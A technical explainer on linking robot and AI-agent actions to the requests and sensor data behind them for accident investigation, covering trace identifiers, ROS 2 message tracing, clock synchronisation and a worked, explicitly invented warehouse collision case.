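9c07   supervisor: stop                               4f2a, plan v4
b310   battery at 18%: return to dock                 charging rule, version 6
```

A second attempt at a step keeps the step number, since the robot is still trying to do the same thing. Software must distinguish a real second attempt from a repeated message. If the planner orders a forklift to lower its fork by 10 cm and the acknowledgement gets lost, the planner may send the order again, and a controller that treats this as a new order will lower the fork by 20 cm in total. RegenHarness gives each order a key, and when the same key arrives twice, it returns the existing record instead of starting another movement. A new attempt that the software has authorised gets its own identifier.

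During replanning, the planner may adopt version 4 of a plan while the wheels are still carrying out a command from version 3, so each command must keep the number of the plan that produced it. Results need the number too. RegenHarness rejects a result if the task record has changed version since the attempt began, because a valid "arrived" for the old target is not evidence of arrival at the new one.

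The supervisor's stop gets its own trace identifier. If the software filed the stop under 4f2a, it would look like a consequence of the pallet request rather than a person's intervention. A span link, which is a reference from a span to any other span, connects the stop to the plan it interrupted. The record should include who pressed stop, from where, and what they could see on their screen. An automatic speed cut by a safety layer, by contrast, alters an existing command, so it belongs in that command's record.

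When a robot returns to its dock because its battery is low, the originating request is a battery reading that met a rule, not a person's instruction. The record should give the reading, the version of the rule and whoever set the threshold. If the software omits this record, the drive to the dock may have no identifier, or it may pick up the identifier of the last pallet job. Sigelman and colleagues saw Dapper make the second kind of error, occasionally tying an event to an unrelated request. If the robot hit somebody during a drive recorded under the pallet job's identifier, the trace would lead investigators to the person who had ordered the pallet.

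### A mission from spoken request to spoken report

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese property-management company Country Garden Services Group, describe one complete mission with linked records. Someone told a four-legged robot, "Help me go and check the office storage area" (the paper's translation). Software turned the 8.16-second recording of this instruction into text.

The robot walked a 17.62-metre route to the storage area and stopped 0.11 metres from the target, according to its own software. It turned on the spot in stages and took eight photographs. A vision-language model examined them and reported boxes blocking a passage. The software sent four of the photographs and the text of the report to a group chat, and the robot walked back and spoke its findings aloud. The mission took 259.94 seconds.

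The same task identifier appears in the record of the spoken exchange and in the record of the mission. The records also contain checksums, short values calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly change if the file does. The checksums of the transcript and all eight photographs matched those in the mission record. Navigation receipts point to the recordings of the outward and return walks. Someone who doubted the report about the boxes could trace the spoken sentence to the exact photographs behind it, and from there to the original voice recording.

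The person had asked the robot only to check the storage area. A stored profile for warehouse inspections added the return trip and the report. If the robot had knocked somebody over on the way back, its operator would have needed a record of that profile to explain why it was walking there.

On the return leg, the robot made little progress for a while. The planner's logs show that it rejected paths that risked a collision and replanned before the robot moved on. RegenHarness treats such adjustments as internal to the planner and does not count them as mission-level recovery actions. An investigator can use the receipt to find the right recording, but needs the planner's own log to see the choice of one path over another. If the plan version changed only at the mission level, it would be too coarse for reconstructing a collision in those seconds.

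This demonstration by the system's developers covers one mission with matching records, so it cannot show how often links break or whether they would survive a crash or a power cut. Wang and colleagues describe a protocol for comparing their software with simpler versions under faults such as repeated requests and interrupted runs, but they report no results from it.

### Why the identifier has to be carried

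Investigators could, in principle, match the records up afterwards without changing the software. Sigelman and colleagues considered tools that do this by inferring the links between messages statistically, but such tools need more data to become accurate. That may be acceptable for finding out why searches are slow on average, but an accident usually happens once and may not provide enough data.

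More data of the same kind would not help answer some questions. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) studies AI agents that use office software on people's behalf. It examines whether logs can show which actions an agent took under which delegation, defined as a lasting permission that a person or service gives to an agent.

The true assignment matches each recorded event with the delegation behind it. Mishra and Sharad prove that if neither the logged details nor the parent links contain the delegation, at least two different assignments fit the same log. Their proof takes any log and divides its events between two delegations in two different ways. Nothing in the log depends on the division, so the log is identical in both cases. With six events and two delegations, there are 64 possible divisions, and all of them fit the log.

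The six-event example does not illustrate this, because all the events from the first software tool also belong to the first trace, so dividing the events by tool or by trace gives the same result. The proof does not rely on that example, and a later one does illustrate the point. An agent performs five actions for one user in two programs, and each action has its own trace identifier. The actions look like one job when grouped by time, two when grouped by program, and five when grouped by trace.

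The argument also applies to robots, because it does not depend on what the events are. Suppose a shift manager has authorised a robot to restock aisle 4 and a technician has authorised it to make test runs there, both on the same afternoon. The robot hits somebody in the aisle. Its log records the time, position and speed, which are all consistent with either permission. The result assumes that nothing in the log shows which permission the robot was acting on. If only the technician's permission allowed speeds above 1 m/s and the robot was moving at 1.2 m/s, the investigator could work out that it was on a test run, or at least that something had gone wrong with the speed limit.

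A trace identifier only partly solves this problem, because permissions and traces have different boundaries. The manager's permission may cover forty pallet requests, each with its own trace. One trace may also involve several permissions, for example when the robot calls the landlord's lift. In Mishra and Sharad's simulated workloads, a typical delegation was spread over 35 unconnected groups of events in one workflow, 55 in another and one in the third. They chose the settings as a stress test, so the figures do not describe normal operation. They propose giving each delegation its own identifier, separate from the trace identifier, and linking it to any wider delegation it came from. In the warehouse scheme, this identifier would go in the request record, under authority, and every later record would carry a copy.

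They also specify that a gateway between the agent and its tools creates the delegation identifier, ties it to a verified person or service, and attaches it to each action, because an agent that filled in the field itself could name the wrong delegation. The risk is greater between companies. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) requires the parent's consent before a record from one company's system can claim a parent in another's.

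If the delegation is missing, the gateway writes "unbound/unknown" instead of leaving the field empty. Robot developers could do the same when a trace identifier is lost, so that a restarted trace would at least show that something should have come before it. However, a gateway can label only what passes through it. If the technician drives the robot from a handset plugged directly into the motor controller, the movement will have no label unless the controller adds one.

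### Declaring the purpose in advance

Identifiers connect a command to a plan, but they do not show what the planner was trying to achieve. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes that an AI agent declare its goal, the basis for its reasoning and its confidence to a separate control component before every action. That component logs the declaration, decides whether to allow the action and afterwards compares the agent's action with its declaration. Any mismatch is logged as a critical finding and referred to a person. An agent that retries after a refusal must cite the refusal and describe how its reasoning has changed.

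*Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026) puts the intended action in a message with a unique identifier and the chain of permissions behind the action. The result must carry the same identifier. If the message arrives a second time, the receiving component must not act on it again.

In Or's example of the stale map, the robot might declare that it was taking the shortcut because the map showed a clear aisle, and that its confidence was 97 percent. It would then do what it had declared, so the comparison would find nothing wrong. The declaration would still be useful, because it would lead the investigator to the map and the robot made it before anyone knew about the collision. But the declaration is also a model output, and the reason it gives may not be what produced the action. Declarations also suit a plan or a step better than motor commands, which a controller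 may issue many times a second. A vision-language-action model that outputs only movements produces no reasons it could declare, though Sato does include a reduced form of declaration for agents with limited reasoning ability.

Both documents are individual Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. An individual draft has no standing as a standard. Sato's draft is labelled "Standards Track", the status Sato hopes it will reach. The IETF's page for Vandoulas's draft lists no working stream, and that version was due to expire on 15 July 2026. Sato's expires on 10 December.

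## How are sensor data and control loops linked to a request?

A trace identifier can follow a request down to a motor command because each component along the way starts the next one. The command also depends on sensor data, which arrive separately. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, publishes scans whether or not the robot has received a request, so a scan has no request to copy an identifier from.

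Publish-subscribe messaging adds two complications. First, several components may read the same scan. One updates the map, another looks for obstacles and a third estimates the robot's position. Second, a command often depends on several messages that arrived at different times. To set a speed, a controller might combine the latest obstacle list with a position estimate and a route kept in memory. Parent links cannot represent all three dependencies, because a span has at most one parent, as Packt's *Correlating spans with links* explains, so the spans of a trace form a tree.

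*How to Implement End-to-End Tracing in ROS 2 (Nav2) with OpenTelemetry* is a post by a developer who had run into these problems with Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2. The developer wanted to follow a request such as "move to location" through every component, and control commands all the way to the motors. But Nav2 passes much of its data through topics. Besides the problem of several receivers, the developer did not know how to keep the trace context when one component's output becomes another's input, or when senders and receivers run at different times. An engineer who had worked on message tracing replied that the existing method had no concept of a request, so users would have to define one. They might, for example, count "move to location" as complete when the last component involved has received its message.

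Control loops make it even harder to say what belongs to a request. A motor controller might compare the measured wheel speed with the target 500 times a second and correct the difference. Each correction changes the next measurement, so every command depends partly on the ones before it. A span for each cycle would add 650 spans to the 1.3-second command in the pallet example. An investigator who traced the command's dependencies back far enough would reach every scan that had ever gone into the map. In practice the search has to stop somewhere, such as at a numbered version of the map.

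### Following messages through ROS 2

Software can record what ROS 2 does and work out the links afterwards, without adding an identifier to each message. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (Bédard, Lajoie and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this using tracepoints, which are small instructions inside ROS 2 and its communication software. The tracepoints write a timestamped entry whenever a component publishes or receives a message, or starts or finishes a callback, a function that runs when a message arrives or a timer goes off.

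The analysis first collects these entries in a database. Tracepoints identify a sender or receiver by its memory address. Two programs can use the same address, so the database also uses the process ID and an identifier for the computer.

The next step is to match each published message with its copies at the receivers. Bédard and colleagues call these matches transport links. ROS 2 gives receivers the time each message left the sender, to the nanosecond, and the analysis looks for the same source timestamp on the same topic. They would have preferred to use the sender's identifier instead of the topic, but a bug in one of the communication packages made the identifier unreliable. The analysis could mix up messages only if two senders published on the same topic in the same nanosecond.

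Transport links show how a message got from one component to another. To find out what a component did with the message, the analysis also needs causal links between incoming and outgoing messages. If a component publishes an obstacle list while its callback for a scan is running, and on the same thread, the analysis links the scan to the list. This direct link needs no help from a developer, but it relies on timing alone, so the analysis would also link the scan to an unrelated status message published during the callback.

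Many components store incoming messages and use them later, but ROS 2 does not record what their code does with the stored copies. Bédard and colleagues define two types of indirect link for these components. In a periodic asynchronous link, a timer triggers the component to compute its output from the newest stored message on each input topic. In a partial synchronous link, the component waits until it has a message from every input, then publishes a result and clears the stored messages.

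| Link | Example in the warehouse robot | Needs a developer's annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | The obstacle detector receives a scan from the lidar | No |
| Direct | The detector processes the scan and immediately publishes an obstacle list | No |
| Periodic asynchronous | Every 50 ms, the speed controller uses the latest obstacles, position and route | Yes |
| Partial synchronous | A component waits for a colour image and a depth image, then combines them | Yes |

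The annotation is a tracepoint that runs once at start-up and lists the type of link, the inputs and the outputs. It does not change the messages or the component's logic. Without it, the analysis would link a combined image only to the later of its two inputs. A wrong annotation, or a component that stores data in some other way, produces a graph with missing or false links.

Finally, the analysis joins all the links into a graph, working forwards and backwards from any message. An engineer can find the commands that used a given scan, or the scans behind a given command. A command appears in both this graph and the trace, so an investigator can start there and follow the trace identifier to the request and the message links to the sensor data.

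### One lidar message, three vehicle commands

Bédard and colleagues tried the method on a reference system modelled on Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving cars. They spread its components over two computers and followed one message from a front lidar. Because components with timers reused stored data, that message led to three separate messages to the vehicle interface, the first after 370 ms and the third after 571 ms. A machine travelling at 1.5 m/s would cover about 86 cm in 571 ms. An investigator who assumed that each command came from the newest scan could therefore reconstruct the scene from the wrong scan.

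The reference system copies Autoware's connections but replaces its calculations with artificial processor work, so those delays do not describe a real car. The delays also depended on how the components shared threads, and letting two callbacks run at the same time cut the first delay to 298 ms.

Tracing could distort what it records if it slowed the robot down. To measure the slowdown, Bédard and colleagues ran a simpler chain with five message transfers for 20 minutes without tracing and again with it. Tracing added an average of 0.16 ms to a total of about 260 ms. That delay is small enough for ordinary use, but they tested on a desktop processor with power-saving features turned off, and tracing might add more delay on a small onboard computer.

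Lajoie, Bédard and Beltrame (2022), in *Analyze, Debug, Optimize*, tested a real mapping robot that sent camera images over Wi-Fi to a second computer, which built the map. The overloaded network delayed messages by up to 500 ms, and in the period they examined, only one image led to significant processing by the mapping software. A camera could therefore capture a worker in an image that never affects the map. An investigator with only the stored images would probably assume that the robot had used them.

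The method does not fully trace coordinate transforms, which ROS 2 components use to convert a position measured by a sensor into a position on the map. Components publish transforms on a shared topic called /tf, and ROS 2 buffers them until a component looks one up. The analysis does not detect the lookup, so the graph follows a transform only until it arrives. Suppose the robot's estimate of its own position is half a metre out. The lidar detects the worker correctly, but the transform places her half a metre from where she is standing. The graph would lead the investigator to the accurate scan and leave out the transform that caused the error.

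### CARET and TILDE

Later tools deal with some of these gaps. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two that the self-driving company TIER IV publishes. CARET adds tracepoints that detect messages lost on the way to their destination. While the system is running, TILDE publishes a small tracking message alongside each ordinary message to record which inputs went into which output. A separate component at the end of the chain collects the tracking messages and reports missed deadlines.

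CARET also needs someone to describe what happens inside each component. TIER IV's *How to define intra-node data path* offers two main rules and shows how the simpler one, which links each output to the most recent input, can go wrong. If a component's timer goes off while it is still processing a new message, and it publishes a result based on the previous one, CARET links that result to the new message, which had no part in it. After an accident, this could make it look as if the robot had acted on a scan that showed the worker when it had used the scan before.

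The alternative rule links an output only to inputs that the component has finished processing. The developer must specify which callback passes data to which, and the rule can overstate delays when callbacks run in parallel. Neither rule shows when a component took a message out of a buffer.

TIER IV's *TILDE, a framework tools to detect deadline overrun* presents TILDE as the remedy because it records which buffered messages the application uses. However, TILDE takes more work to install. According to its developers' introduction, *TILDE, message tracking framework across multiple nodes*, programmers have to replace the standard ROS 2 functions for sending and receiving messages with TILDE's own. If they do not specify which buffered message an output used, TILDE assumes the output used the latest message on each topic. An investigator therefore needs to know whether a link records actual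 use or this default.

All these tools work within ROS 2, but cars often combine it with other software. *BA-TRACE* (Ito, Iwakami and colleagues, 2026) follows data between ROS 2 and the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform, a standard software platform for cars. A converter program translates messages between the two. Because the converter is the only component that handles both forms of a message, *BA-TRACE* adds tracepoints and matching identifiers there and leaves the applications on either side unchanged.

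They tested this in a simulation in which a car cuts in front of the automated vehicle and stops suddenly. The lidar data went from ROS 2 to an object detector on the AUTOSAR side, and the result came back to ROS 2, which issued the stop command. Ito and colleagues measured coverage as the share of expected links that appeared in the trace:

coverage = |observed links ∩ expected links| / |expected links|

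The result was 100 percent, but the list of expected links came from the design files, so a connection missing from those files could also be missing from the trace without lowering the score. Ito and colleagues say the result shows that the path was traceable, not that the vehicle behaved correctly or safely.

### Attaching measurements to a request

The easiest way to connect telemetry to a request is by time. In the pallet example, the command to drive at 1.2 m/s ran from 09:14:06.80 to 09:14:08.10, so an investigator could collect every wheel reading from that interval. This needs no change to the wheel sensors, but it can miss relevant data at both ends. The scan that prompted the command was taken before the interval began. And if the robot brakes at 1.6 m/s² when the command ends, it takes another 0.75 seconds to stop, so a collision at 09:14:08.50 would fall outside the interval.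 A wider interval would include the collision but might also include readings that belong to the next command.

Span links remove the need to guess which data the software used. A span can have any number of links. *Span Links*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, recommends them where several operations converge in one. A speed command that uses a scan, a map and a position estimate is one such case. To make these links possible, the lidar software opens a span in a separate trace for each scan and sends the span's identifiers with the data.

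Links also solve the problem of a movement that serves two requests. SigNoz's *Span Links* gives the example of a program that collects requests during the day and handles them together once an hour, in a single span with links to every request. Suppose the pallet robot has also received a request to count the stock in aisle 4, and the planner combines the two trips:

```
trace  span  parent  operation                        links to
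4f2a   01    none    request: move to target pallet   none
7e90   01    none    request: count stock in aisle 4  none
a6f0   01    none    lidar scan                       none
b27c   01    none    map update, version 61           a6f0/01
c8d1   01    none    drive along aisle 4              4f2a/01, 7e90/01
c8d1   02    01      command: 1.2 m/s                 a6f0/01, b27c/01
```

If the software had recorded the drive under the pallet request alone, someone examining the stock-count request would find no movement. The links still do not show which request determined the speed. If the stock count required 0.4 m/s so that the camera could read the labels, the record of the plan should give the reason the robot was travelling at 1.2 m/s.

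The stale map in Or's warehouse example would now appear in the record, because the command is linked to the map version it used. The developer has to create that link in the component that reads the map. Some tracing libraries, including the Perl library on MetaCPAN, accept links only when a program creates a span. With such a library, if the stock-count request arrived when the robot was halfway down the aisle, the software would have to open a new span for the rest of the drive.

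### Clocks

Matching records by time works only if the clocks agree, and a robot may have separate clocks in its computers, sensors and motor controllers. The offset is the difference between two clocks at a given moment. Drift is the rate at which the offset changes, because no two clocks run at exactly the same speed. If the offset is θ₀ when the clocks are last compared and the drift is a constant ρ, then after t seconds the offset is

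θ(t) = θ₀ + ρt

A clock that gains 20 microseconds every second would be 50 ms fast after 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

A clock error of 50 ms misplaces a machine moving at 1.5 m/s by 7.5 cm. It can also reverse the apparent order of two events. Suppose a robot's obstacle detector registers a worker at 09:14:07.000 and the motor controller receives an order to brake at 09:14:07.030. If the controller's clock is 50 ms slow, it logs the order at 09:14:06.980. The combined log then shows the robot braking 20 ms before it detects the worker, and an investigator might look for another reason for the braking. If each clock can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, timestamps from two clocks establish an order only when they are more than 2ε apart.

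Links between messages can correct the order of events. If the brake command is linked to the detection, the detection came first, even if the timestamps put it later, because a component cannot use a message before another has sent it. But the links do not show how long the robot took to react.

The usual way to synchronise computers is the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A computer sends a message at t₁ on its own clock, a time server receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ on the server's clock, and the reply arrives at t₄ on the computer's clock. The computer then estimates how far it is behind the server:

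offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

The formula assumes that both messages take equally long. If the outward message takes 100 ms longer than the reply, as could happen on a congested wireless network, the estimate is wrong by 50 ms.

The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) uses a similar exchange, but network hardware can timestamp the messages as they leave and arrive, which removes most of the delay that software adds. PTP also corrects drift by comparing how much time passes on each clock between two messages. *Supporting Deterministic Traffic on Standard NICs* (2025) simulated PTP with imperfect timestamps. When the clock's smallest step grew from 0.8 to 12 microseconds, the median offset error rose from 0.5 to 2.7 microseconds. Timestamp errors also leave part of the drift uncorrected, and this can build up.

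On real robots, PTP is usually far more accurate than an accident investigation needs. *Boxi* (2025), which describes a sensor unit for robots, reports that its computers' system clocks differed from their network clocks by less than 10 microseconds. In rare cases, after lost network packets, the difference on one computer exceeded 1 ms. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels only 1.5 mm in 1 ms.

Outdoors, satellite receivers can supply an electrical timing pulse every second. The farm robot in *The Rosario Dataset v2* (2025) used such pulses, and its clock took up to 30 seconds to settle after startup. Some robots combine several methods. The one in *ShanghaiTech Mapping Robot is All You Need* (2024) has a central timing board that triggers cameras by wire, sends its lidars a pulse like a satellite receiver's and synchronises the computers by PTP.

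The larger errors tend to come from devices outside the synchronisation scheme. In *i2Nav-Robot* (2025), the cameras, lidars and motion sensors had timestamps accurate to microseconds. The radar and wheel sensors had no connection for hardware synchronisation, so the computer stamped their data on arrival. Measuring the fixed delays afterwards brought these sensors to within milliseconds. *MILUV* (2025), which recorded flights by several drones, set the computers' clocks by NTP at the start of each experiment but left the clocks in the drones' ranging radios unsynchronised. Setting the clocks once may be enough for a short flight, but on a warehouse robot that runs all day, drift would accumulate for hours.

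*Simultaneous Triggering and Synchronization of Sensors and Onboard Computers* (2025) criticises earlier designs that timed the sensors accurately but left the main computer's clock unsynchronised. With such a design, an investigator could line up the sensor records with each other but not reliably with the computer's decisions.

Since any synchronization method can fail during operation, a robot should also log how far apart its clocks are. *Boxi* recorded these offsets every second, and ROS Index's *sync_tooling_msgs repository* describes a TIER IV tool that monitors PTP on a running system. With such a log, an investigator can correct the timestamps or at least state how uncertain they are. The draft standard for the ethical black box provides a cruder check by storing the recorder's time next to the robot's, but the difference between them includes the time the data took to reach the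 recorder.

If nobody logged the clock offsets, investigators can sometimes recover them. Bédard and colleagues synchronised the traces from their Autoware experiment afterwards, using records of network packets. A packet cannot arrive before it leaves, so packets sent in both directions limit how far apart the clocks can have been. An impact recorded in two logs can also give the offset at that moment, and a second shared event some time later can give the drift.

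### When the model produces no plan

When a vision-language-action model produces no plan to link to a command, the robot can still record each run of the model as a span linked to the request and the exact camera frames. The span should include the data Wang and colleagues list for replaying a planning decision, including the settings and any random values. It should also include the robot's joint positions and the model's output before any safety layer changed it.

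These models often generate a short series of movements at a time. If one run covers the next second, a command at the end of the series is based on an image that is at least a second old, even if the camera has taken 30 newer ones. Each series therefore needs its own identifier, in place of the plan version, and each command needs to include its position in the series. Otherwise an investigator would probably match the command to the newest image.

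*Qubit-to-Motion* (2026) shows how to keep similar records for a simpler learned system. In simulation, a trained policy decides which object a robot should pack next, and software turns that choice into a route with seven waypoints. An engineer can trace an object's recorded final position back to the action the policy chose, the probabilities it gave to the available actions and the intermediate values behind them. The engineer can also trace the choice forward to the waypoints and the recorded motion.

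An investigator can see from the probabilities whether an alternative was a close second, but not why the policy ranked the options as it did. The probabilities are easier to record for this policy, which chooses from a list of objects, than for a model that outputs joint movements directly. Some vision-language-action models build movements from discrete units, with a probability for each. Others gradually refine random noise into a movement and produce no such list of alternatives.

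### Recording how the robot interpreted the scene

A camera frame shows what was in front of the robot, but the software may have interpreted it wrongly. The European TraceBot project developed a system that records the software's interpretations alongside the raw sensor data. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum et al., 2025) describes its use in sterility testing, which checks pharmaceutical products for contamination. Some objects in this work are transparent and therefore hard for a robot to recognise.

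The system has three layers. The first divides perception into separate methods, such as detecting an object or estimating its position, and records which methods ran, in what order and with what results. It also stores the system's confidence in each result and the reasons for choosing a method. If the software identified a bottle with low confidence and then switched to another method, the log contains both attempts.

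In the second layer, the robot simulates an action before carrying it out and afterwards compares the expected result with what its sensors recorded. If a bottle should be standing upright but the camera shows it on its side, the software records the mismatch and generates a possible explanation. In the third layer, the software answers questions about whether a step succeeded. Each answer includes a yes or no, a confidence value, an explanation and possibly a recovery plan.

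For the worker in the aisle, records from the first layer could show whether the software missed her altogether or detected a person with 30 percent confidence and discarded the result because the threshold was 50 percent. The two faults look the same from outside, but an engineer would check the model or its training data for the first and the threshold for the second.

Alt and colleagues' approach records the choice between perception methods, but a neural network inside one of those methods remains as hard to explain as before, so their claim that the approach eliminates the black-box problem goes too far. The explanations for mismatches come from simulation and stored rules about how objects behave, so they can be wrong if the simulation is wrong. Alt and colleagues also hypothesize that such logs may increase trust in the robot. An investigator should treat the recorded confidence values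 and method choices as evidence of what the software did, and the generated explanations as suggestions to check.

A robot can also keep using an interpretation after the moment captured in the image behind it has passed. *Traceable World State* (2026) proposes storing the robot's model of its surroundings in numbered versions, each with a confidence value and references to the supporting evidence. For the pallet task, version 61 might list aisle 4 as clear, with 97 percent confidence, based on a scan from 09:02. If the planner's span linked to that version, an investigator could see that the robot entered the aisle at 09:14 on 12-minute-old evidence. The prototype passed 38 tests of whether the software follows its own rules, but those tests do not show whether it could keep up with the sensors on a moving robot.

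## How is the chain of events rebuilt after an accident?

Winfield and colleagues divide an accident investigation into four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and putting remedies in place. Linked records mainly help with analysing the facts, because investigators can follow the links back from the harm.

The accident in the table is invented. A supervisor asks a warehouse robot to clear aisle 7, where somebody has left a wheeled cage of returned goods. The robot takes the cage towards the north end, finds the way blocked, replans once and heads south. It then hits a worker who has stepped out from between the racks. The robot's mapping computer is supposed to build a new obstacle map every 0.2 seconds and send it by cable to the drive computer, which renews the speed command once a second. The table omits earlier scans, maps and speed commands.

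| Trace/span | Parent | Links to | Seconds after request | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5c18/01 | None | None | 0.00 | Supervisor's request: clear aisle 7 |
| 5c18/02 | 01 | None | 0.60 | Plan, version 1: leave by the north end |
| 5c18/03 | 02 | None | 24.10 | Attempt 1: north end blocked |
| 5c18/04 | 03 | None | 24.50 | Plan, version 2: leave by the south end |
| 5c18/05 | 04 | None | 25.00 | Skill: follow aisle |
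| d900/01 | None | None | 37.10 | Mapping computer: temperature warning |
| e3a0/01 | None | None | 38.35 | Lidar scan 8812 |
| e3b7/01 | None | e3a0/01 | 38.40 | Obstacle map, version 212: aisle clear |
| 71f4/01 | None | None | 38.70 | Request to another robot: count stock in aisle 3 |
| 5c18/06 | 05 | e3b7/01 | 39.00 | Command: 1.2 m/s |
| f05c/01 | None | 5c18/06 | 39.80 | Bumper contact, emergency stop |

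### Saving the records

A full recorder overwrites its oldest entries, so a robot that goes back to work can erase the record of an accident within minutes. An operator's storage rules can also remove evidence. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) estimates that a full record of one robot's decisions takes up 1.7 to 4.2 GB a day, and proposes keeping all of it for only 24 hours. After that, the operator would keep complete records of decisions that the software had flagged and summaries of routine ones. If a worker reported a bruise two days after an accident that the software hadn't flagged, the investigator would get only a summary.

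Switching the robot off can also lose data, because a computer may hold its latest entries in memory before saving them. In aisle 7, the emergency stop cut power to the mapping computer, whose log ends at map version 212. The drive computer kept running and saved its own log and the raw lidar scans. Investigators copy the logs and scans, along with the software versions and the footage from a warehouse camera. They then correct the times for clock error, here by adding 40 ms to the bumper's timestamps and subtracting two seconds from the camera's. The times in the table include these corrections.

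### Working back from the contact

Investigators next decide which harmful event or events to explain. In the staged exoskeleton accident, the volunteers soon realised they were investigating both the supervisor's fall and the later accident with the box. Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis, in which a team puts each harmful event at the top of a graph and works downwards through the reasons for it. The graph for the fictional care robot has one part for Rose's fall and another for the missing alarm. Aisle 7 has a single starting point, the contact at 39.80 seconds.

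No request started the contact, so its record has no parent, but the bumper's software linked the record to command 5c18/06, which was in force at that moment. From that command, the parent links lead back through the skill, the second plan, the failed attempt and the first plan to the supervisor's request. The command's span link leads to map version 212 and from there to lidar scan 8812.

Investigators should follow both branches to the end, even if they find a fault early. *AUDITA* (2026) draws on 42 public records of robot accidents, largely from US workplace-safety sources. In every accident with several failures, the harm happened only because those failures combined. Most of the records cover industrial accidents, and only one involves a chain of delegation like those among AI agents, so they are a limited guide to newer machines.

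Programmers call this kind of search backward slicing. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*, use it on failed runs of software agents. A language model first reads the agent's source code and maps its data dependencies, where one module uses another's output, and its control dependencies, where one module decides whether another runs. The search then follows both kinds backwards from the visible failure and drops every step that has no path to it. If an agent tried three independent approaches and one crashed, the search would ignore the other two, however close in time they were.

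In the aisle 7 records, parent links roughly correspond to control dependencies and span links to data dependencies. No chain of links connects the stock count in aisle 3 or the temperature warning to the contact, although the stock count began only 1.1 seconds before it. A search that followed only parent links would also miss the obstacle map. Investigators should set unconnected records aside but keep them, because a developer may have failed to record a link.

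Chang and colleagues' results give only weak evidence that slicing finds the true origin of a failure. In tests with agents that verify computer programs, their method moved the diagnosis to an earlier step in 12 of 25 failed runs. In one example, a repair module repeated itself until time ran out, and the search traced the loop to a controller that had chosen an unsuitable repair path. But the faults arose naturally, so the researchers had no planted origin to compare with the diagnosis.

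Chang and colleagues tested the diagnoses indirectly, by using them to rewrite the agents' instructions. The agents then solved 56 percent of the test tasks, compared with 54 percent without the slicing step. If this test used the same 50 tasks as the paper's cost comparison, the difference is one task. The method also needs access to the agent's code or to the software that runs it, and someone investigating a robot accident may not have that access for a supplier's closed component.

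Investigators can tell from the aisle 7 records that the supervisor made the request, that version 2 of the plan was in force, and that the drive computer commanded 1.2 m/s using a map that was 0.6 seconds old (39.00 − 38.40). A robot moving at that speed covers 72 cm in 0.6 seconds.

Investigators need telemetry to find out how fast the robot was really moving and where the worker was. The wheel sensors read 1.2 m/s until contact. Scan 8812 shows an empty aisle, but the next stored scan, 0.2 seconds later, shows the worker. The map was therefore accurate when the mapping computer built it but out of date by the time the drive computer used it. If the worker had been visible in scan 8812, the investigators would have looked for a fault in the obstacle detection instead.

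*HumanCLAW* (2026), which tests vision-language models that control a simulated body, uses fixed rules to make a similar distinction. When a model fails to find an object, software replays the log to check how large the object appeared in the camera view. If the object covered at least 100 pixels of a 512-by-512 image at any step and the model never acknowledged it, the software labels the failure "target in view but not seen". Anyone who applies the rules to the same log gets the same label. But the simulator supplies exact distances and contacts, which investigators in a real warehouse would have to estimate. Each failure also gets only one label, from the first rule that matches, so the method would not suit an accident with several contributing faults.

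### Listing what is missing

Why-because analysis includes events that should have happened but did not, which Winfield and colleagues call "unevents". Rose's robot could have learned of her fall in four ways, and the investigators had to explain why each failed. For example, the robot had probably been too far away to hear her call, because without its connection to the home's hub it did not know where she was.

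In aisle 7, the chain contains no brake command before the contact because the drive computer was using a map with nobody on it. By 39.00 seconds, the mapping computer should have built at least two newer versions of the map, but no log contains them. The mapping software may have stalled and never built them, or it may have built them, failed to deliver them to the drive computer, and then lost its own record of them when the power went off. The surviving records fit both explanations.

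After the restart, the software began numbering versions from 1 again, so investigators cannot use the next version number to determine what happened. If the numbering had continued, a 213 would have suggested a stall, and a higher number would have meant that the computer had built the missing maps. The temperature warning makes a stall more likely, because an overheated processor may slow down, but it does not prove one. The investigators should therefore report both explanations.

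Regular "heartbeat" entries, which show only that a machine is on and working, can narrow such gaps. Winfield and colleagues suggested them after the exoskeleton trial, where a log full of zeros could have meant that either the robot or the recorder had failed. In aisle 7, the mapping computer could have sent the drive computer heartbeats that included its latest map version. Investigators could then have determined whether the mapping computer had stalled or its maps had not been delivered, unless a broken connection had stopped the heartbeats too.

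The two explanations require different repairs, one to the mapping computer and the other to the connection between the computers. But both support the safety recommendation that the drive computer should slow down or stop when its map is too old.

### Checking the chain against other evidence

So far, the investigators have relied mostly on the robot's own records. The 45 cm tyre marks it left on the warehouse floor as it stopped provide an independent check. At the robot's rated braking of 1.6 m/s², marks of that length imply a speed of about √(2 × 1.6 × 0.45) = 1.2 m/s, which matches the wheel sensors. A one-metre mark would have implied about 1.8 m/s and cast doubt on the sensors or the braking figure. The camera footage shows the worker stepping out at about 38.5 seconds, which fits the lidar scans.

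The supervisor remembers telling the robot to clear the aisle once the workers had left, but the request record contains only "clear aisle 7". Winfield and colleagues want recorders to keep both the original sound and the speech software's transcript. With both, the investigators could tell whether the supervisor left out the condition or the software dropped it. Winfield and colleagues also advise investigators to use forensic evidence, where possible, to back up any conclusion about causes that they draw from testimony, because witnesses can be unreliable.

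Investigators can read the logs before or after they interview people, and it is not obvious which is better. Winfield and colleagues report that the two investigators in the exoskeleton trial later thought they should have read the log first, because they might have asked more specific questions. They also warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading, since they record only part of what happened. In aisle 7, an investigator who had read the log would know to ask the supervisor for the exact wording of the request. But the investigator might not think to ask whether anybody had told the worker that a robot was coming, because nothing in the log suggests the question. Interviewing people both before and after reading the log would reduce this risk but take longer.

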